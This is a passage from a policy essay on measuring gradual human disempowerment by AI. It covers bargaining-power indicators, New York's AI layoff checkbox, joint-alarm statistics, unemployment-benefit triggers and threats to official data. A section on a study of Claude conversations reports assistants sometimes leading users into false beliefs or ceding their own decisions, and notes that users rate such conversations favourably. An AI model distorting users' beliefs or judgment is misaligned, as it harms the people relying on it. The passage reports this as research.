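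But the index does not exist yet. An OECD handbook describes ten steps for building one, and Kim and colleagues have completed the first, a theoretical framework. They recommend that experts settle the rest over several rounds of surveys and interviews. They also limit the index to power that someone exercises, which seems a mistake for our purpose. Workers who get a raise because their employer fears a strike have leverage even if they never mention striking.

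The small website *Tracking AI Influence* is the most literal attempt so far to track gradual disempowerment. It collects indicators of AI's influence on important functions of society, along with recent news. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't measure leverage directly, because AI's influence can grow while employers and governments need people as much as ever.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

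The largest dataset on AI and disempowerment concerns individual users' beliefs, moral judgments and decisions rather than leverage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. One AI model screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, would adopt the assistant's moral judgments in place of their own, or would let it make important personal decisions.

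Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. These last two figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice often don't return to say so. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

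The ratings are less certain than they look. The model came within one level of a human's rating over 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate and severe risks had become more common, though this could reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Users tended to rate risky conversations more favorably than others, so companies that train assistants on such ratings may have little incentive to fix the problem.

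None of this measures bargaining power. The study defines disempowerment by whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values, and its authors say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. A nurse who lets an assistant write all her messages to her boyfriend may be badly disempowered by this definition, but she and her colleagues could still disrupt their hospital by stopping work. A translator who uses AI sparingly and wisely may count as empowered but have no bargaining power because she has no clients left.

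The two could become connected if people consulted assistants about whether to join a strike, sign a petition or vote. If millions of people took the same cautious advice, they could lose the ability to act together while employers still needed them. A version of this study restricted to such decisions would give a more useful warning than the overall rate does.

### The box that nobody ticked

Governments could also ask employers whether AI has replaced any workers. New York began doing this in March 2025, when it added a checkbox to the notice that companies must file before a mass layoff. Companies tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies had filed notices a little over a year later, and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

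If the answers are honest, AI was a very rare cause of mass layoffs in New York. None of the 160 companies ticked the box, which puts the usual statistical upper limit on the true share at about 2 percent. But companies have given a different impression in public. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. The figure for the same months of 2025, which overlap more with the New York notices, was 54,694, or roughly 5 percent.

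If 5 percent of the New York companies also had a reason to tick the box, the chance that none of 160 would tick it is 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. The comparison is loose, because a few very large employers could account for most of the national cuts. Even so, some companies have probably left the box empty when they should have ticked it. Admitting to the state that AI played a part in a layoff could bring bad publicity or new rules, whereas telling investors about AI can make the layoff sound like progress. The incentives that make New York's count too low could therefore also make the national count too high.

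A warning system based on New York's form would have given no warning, whatever was happening. Giella quotes an employment lawyer, Michael Goldfarb, as saying that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The system would also have missed the young people whom employers never hired, because nobody files a notice about them.

Other states are trying similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026, and from July 2027 California will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey,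 Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Annual reports would at least cover hiring, but they would still rely on employers' own accounts.

It might be better to ask what happened after the layoff. A layoff resembles a strike in reverse, because the employer removes the workers and finds out whether it can do without them. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year its chief executive said that quality had suffered and that the company would recruit people again. A state could check payroll and sales records a year after each mass layoff to see whether output had held up and whether the company had hired anyone back, without relying on the company's explanation.

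## How could the indicators be combined into a usable alarm?

Any single indicator can mislead. For example, an employer can leave a box on a form empty, and an oil shock can lower the labor share. Several unrelated indicators are much less likely to give the same wrong signal at the same time. A joint alarm, which goes off only when a set number of indicators signal together, could therefore be far more reliable than any of them alone, as long as they are unrelated.

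### Three signals out of four

Suppose four indicators each catch 80 percent of lasting losses and signal in 20 percent of other cases. (One such indicator was right only 17 percent of the time when 5 percent of cases ended in a lasting loss.) Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a false signal from one doesn't make a false signal from another any more likely. An alarm that needs at least three signals catches

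4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 82 percent

of losses, and goes off in only

4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 2.7 percent

of other cases. Among 1,000 cases with 50 losses, that makes 41 correct alarms and 26 false ones, so an alarm is right about 61 percent of the time.

Now suppose that a recession occurs in a tenth of all cases and sets off all four indicators. Suppose also that each indicator signals slightly less often the rest of the time, so its overall accuracy is unchanged.

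| Signals required | Losses caught | Alarms that are right, independent errors | Alarms that are right, shared recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Over 99% | 8% | 11% |
| At least 2 | 97% | 22% | 24% |
| At least 3 | 82% | 61% | 29% |
| All 4 | 41% | 93% | 18% |

(The second column assumes independent errors, but the recession changes it by only a point or two.)

When the alarm requires three signals, recessions raise the number of false alarms from 26 to 99, and 95 of the 99 happen during a recession. Requiring all four signals makes the alarm less reliable, because about six in seven unanimous alarms now happen during recessions. Testing each indicator separately would not reveal this problem.

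If people ignored every alarm during a recession, the three-signal rule would still catch 71 percent of losses and be right 89 percent of the time. Ignoring those alarms works only if the shared cause is known and easy to date. It would also delay the warning if employers used a recession to replace people for good.

### Which indicators move together?

Inflation could make two of the four indicators signal together even if nobody had lost leverage. The price increases of spring 2026 lowered the labor share, and they would also have reduced the real value of any benefit a government had fixed in dollars. Inflation is a more likely common cause than a recession, because the labor share tends to rise when a recession begins.

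The other likely cause is a change of government. New leaders may cut benefits, respond to different voters and appoint officials whose preferences are further from the public's, so one election could produce three signals. Political responsiveness and elite-preference divergence also both rely on polls of the public, so less accurate polls would shrink the measured slope between opinion and policy and could change the measured gap between elites and the public.

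Researchers can test whether two indicators are independent without waiting for a lasting loss of bargaining power. Two independent indicators that each signal in 20 percent of years should both signal in about 4 percent of years, or one or two years in 40. If both signaled in six years out of 40, the second would add little information to the first.

A three-signal alarm could also be too slow, because it can't go off until the third indicator gives a signal. Responsiveness studies could take some 16 years to detect a halving of the public's influence, and nobody surveys the most powerful people regularly. For now, only the labor share and welfare attrition could give a signal in time, and inflation moves those two together. A better set would replace the slow indicators with more direct ones, such as what particular groups can charge for their work or how much output a strike stops. It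 would also draw its data from several unrelated sources.

### How sure should people be before they act?

Acting on an alarm has a cost whether or not the alarm is right, and it helps only if it is right. It is therefore worthwhile, on average, when

probability of loss > cost of acting ÷ loss averted.

The loss averted is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that the response prevents it. A response that comes after the point of no return averts nothing, so no probability would justify it.

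The table uses invented numbers, with a lasting loss of leverage set at 1,000.

| Response | Cost | Chance of preventing the loss | Loss averted | Act if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better measurement | 1 | 5% | 50 | 2% |
| Temporary protections, such as longer unemployment benefits | 15 | 15% | 150 | 10% |
| A heavy tax on useful machines | 200 | 50% | 500 | 40% |

At a base rate of 5 percent, better measurement is worthwhile before any alarm goes off. A signal from one indicator (right 17 percent of the time) or a joint alarm with correlated errors (29 percent) justifies temporary protections. Only a joint alarm with independent errors (61 percent) justifies the tax. If the base rate were 1 percent, even that alarm would be right only 23 percent of the time, too low to justify the tax. The order of the measures probably matters more than the exact figures. People can start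 with measures that are easy to cancel and leave the expensive ones until they know more, provided they still have time.

The case against acting on weak signals is serious. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets of this kind have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Extending unemployment benefits can raise unemployment, and the effect seems larger when benefits are initially short. Temporary programs also gain defenders and can be hard to end.

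The formula is open to abuse. If someone values the loss at a million instead of a thousand, the tax becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.04 percent, and almost any signal would justify almost any response. The remedy is to also count the ways a response could itself reduce people's leverage. For example, a government that took emergency powers to protect workers might keep those powers, and even a generous benefit can leave people dependent on whoever pays it.

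Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues instead that uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs does not excuse failing to help workers today. This is persuasive for policies worth having whatever AI does to jobs, but those don't need an alarm. For other policies, the low threshold for measurement and the high one for taxes seem about right.

### An automatic rule and its record

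People can save time by deciding in advance what an alarm will trigger. The United States has done this since 1970 with the Extended Benefits program. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and the program adds 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment in a state is high. The federal government and the state each pay half of the added benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

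The basic trigger is the insured unemployment rate, roughly the share of covered workers claiming regular benefits. It must reach 5 percent and be at least 120 percent of its average at the same time of year in the previous two years. States can also adopt an easier trigger, which starts at an ordinary unemployment rate of 6.5 percent, but only ten had done so before the pandemic.

The program has rarely switched on. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, note that national unemployment didn't reach 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the recession. Congress has instead passed temporary extensions in every recession for 40 years.

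Those improvised extensions worked surprisingly well. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 automatic rules for the years 2001 to 2015. Congress's extensions covered about as many long-term unemployed people as the more generous rules would have, and did so when jobs were scarcer. Rules with an early trigger like Sahm's would have paid more benefits while jobs were still fairly easy to find. When the early trigger used each state's own unemployment rate, it often went off before unemployment stayed level or fell, partly because early state figures are unreliable.

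This is good evidence for letting legislators judge, at least while they have a reason to help. But emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 they dropped from as many as 67 extra weeks to none. The Economic Policy Institute calculates that 27 states would have paid extended benefits in 2014 if a rule had continued them until unemployment fell to 6 percent. If legislators no longer needed their citizens, they might not pass an extension. They could also repeal an automatic rule, but they would have to do it openly, and people would have something definite to oppose.

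The automatic program also failed during the pandemic. As Bell, Hedin and colleagues explain in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, the insured unemployment rate leaves out people who have moved from regular to extended benefits, so it can fall because people have stayed unemployed longer. Minnesota's official rate fell to 4.80 percent in late 2020 and its extended benefits stopped, although the rate would have been 7.41 percent with those people included. The same thing happened in 33 states and territories, and more than 300,000 people were on the program when it ended.

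The comparison with previous years would be even more damaging in an alarm for gradual disempowerment. Suppose a state's insured unemployment rate rises from 3 to 5.5 percent and stays there. After two years, the average for the previous years is also 5.5 percent, so the rate would have to reach 6.6 percent to keep this trigger on. Benefits stop because the high rate has become the baseline. An alarm with the same rule would eventually turn off after a permanent loss of leverage.

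Newer proposals may share this weakness. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed automatically raising unemployment payments and wage insurance when measures of AI displacement reach preset thresholds, then phasing out the increases when conditions stabilise (The Next Web, 2026). But conditions can stabilise after a permanent loss as well as after a recovery. It would be safer to end the extra support only when those measures return to their original levels, though a harmless change, such as an ageing population, could then keep the support running indefinitely.

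Under the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Democrats introduced in October 2026, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The bill also has a section on improving the extended benefit triggers, and it would help in a sudden crisis. But unemployment was only 4.03 percent in November, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, even though employers had been hiring fewer young people for years. A graduate who stops looking for work or settles for a worse job doesn't count as unemployed.

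### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If a falling labor share triggered a tax on AI, business owners could keep the measured share up by taking more of their profit as salary. A welfare agency could record procedural terminations as voluntary withdrawals. Executives would soon learn which survey answers avoided setting off the alarm.

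Changing a definition is easier than falsifying data. The insured unemployment rate included people on extended benefits until Congress removed them in 1980. Bell and colleagues cite a judgment that this and other changes that year "very nearly disabled the program." Whatever Congress intended, the effect became obvious only 40 years later.

A joint alarm offers less protection against manipulation than against chance. If an alarm needs three signals out of four, anyone who can suppress two indicators can keep it from going off. The indicators should therefore come from different organisations, and researchers could keep a few measures out of the rule as a check, since nobody gains by manipulating those.

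Freezing every definition and threshold isn't a solution either. Berger notes that a fall of 6,000 in payroll employment would have caused some panic two or three years ago, but now looks like ordinary noise. Someone has to update the thresholds, and that person could also weaken them. Publishing the old and new versions side by side for several years would make it harder to weaken them unnoticed.

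### Can people rely on official statistics?

In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), after a weak jobs report with large downward revisions. He accused her of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence. He nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the agency, then withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A year later the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the agency, as Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*.

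Mutikani found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data in the meantime. The agency also continues to publish unwelcome numbers. On December 4, 2026, it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, and it lowered its estimates for the previous two months by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Lost capacity looks like a bigger problem than dishonesty so far. By one estimate, more than a third of the agency's senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. The agency has also reduced the sample for its consumer price index. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 left the country without an unemployment rate for October, the first gap in the agency's history. Mutikani describes a plan to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, fears the plan will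 cover the people who produce the statistics. Even accurate figures would be less useful if the public stopped believing them, because people would take longer to agree that a signal was real.

The government ended another survey outright in September 2025, shortly after a new law cut food assistance. The Department of Agriculture had used the survey for 30 years to measure how many households had trouble affording enough food, but called it "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous" when cancelling it. In the last results, the share was 13.7 percent in 2024, the highest in a decade. Douglas (2026), in *Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder*, quotes several economists who say no other source is as good. The department replies that other surveys still collect data on hunger.

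A survey like this one helps researchers track welfare attrition by estimating how many people are in need, since enrollment figures alone can't show a benefit's reach. Maine has passed a law to run its own annual survey and expects to report by early 2027. Democrats in Congress have introduced bills to restore the national survey, but the usual report did not appear in September 2026, as Bread for the World notes in *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026).

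Falling response rates are a slower problem that no government chose. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that response rates for the two surveys behind the monthly jobs report fell between 2015 and 2025, from 87 to 69 percent for households and from 62 to 42 percent for employers. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* puts the household rate at 64 percent in November 2025, just after the shutdown.

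In April 2025 BLS relaxed the precision standard for its household survey, which now has to be able to detect a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate instead of 0.2. Since precision depends on the square root of the sample size, a sample less than half as large could meet the new standard (0.2² ÷ 0.3² = 0.44).

A biased sample would be worse than a small one, but there is little sign of serious bias in the unemployment rate. Brookings cites an estimate that bias may not appear until response rates drop below 30 percent. It also describes a study that found an upward bias in reported incomes since 2020, which the Census Bureau has tried to correct with new weights. The studies GAO reviewed did not test for bias in the main employment figures after 2021. The agencies plan to let households answer online from 2027, though a lack of money may delay this. BLS maintains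 in *CPS Response Rates* that its estimates are still reliable, but warns that a further decline in response rates would make changes harder to detect, especially in small groups. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI are one such group.

Several of these sources also depend on the same household survey, so an alarm built on them could lose them all at once. The unemployment rate, the cancelled food questions, one of the triggers for extended benefits and the Atlanta Fed's Wage Growth Tracker all come from it. The tracker stopped appearing for a while after the shutdown, as Miller and Pitts (2026) describe in *More than Missing Data*.

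Payroll companies' data and employers' unemployment insurance tax records would make useful substitutes. The tax records cover about 97 percent of jobs, and BLS already uses them to correct its employer survey each year, but they arrive months late. A joint alarm could also count an indicator as signalling if its publisher discontinued it without an adequate replacement. This would cause some false alarms, but it would remove the advantage of ending an indicator to keep it from signalling.
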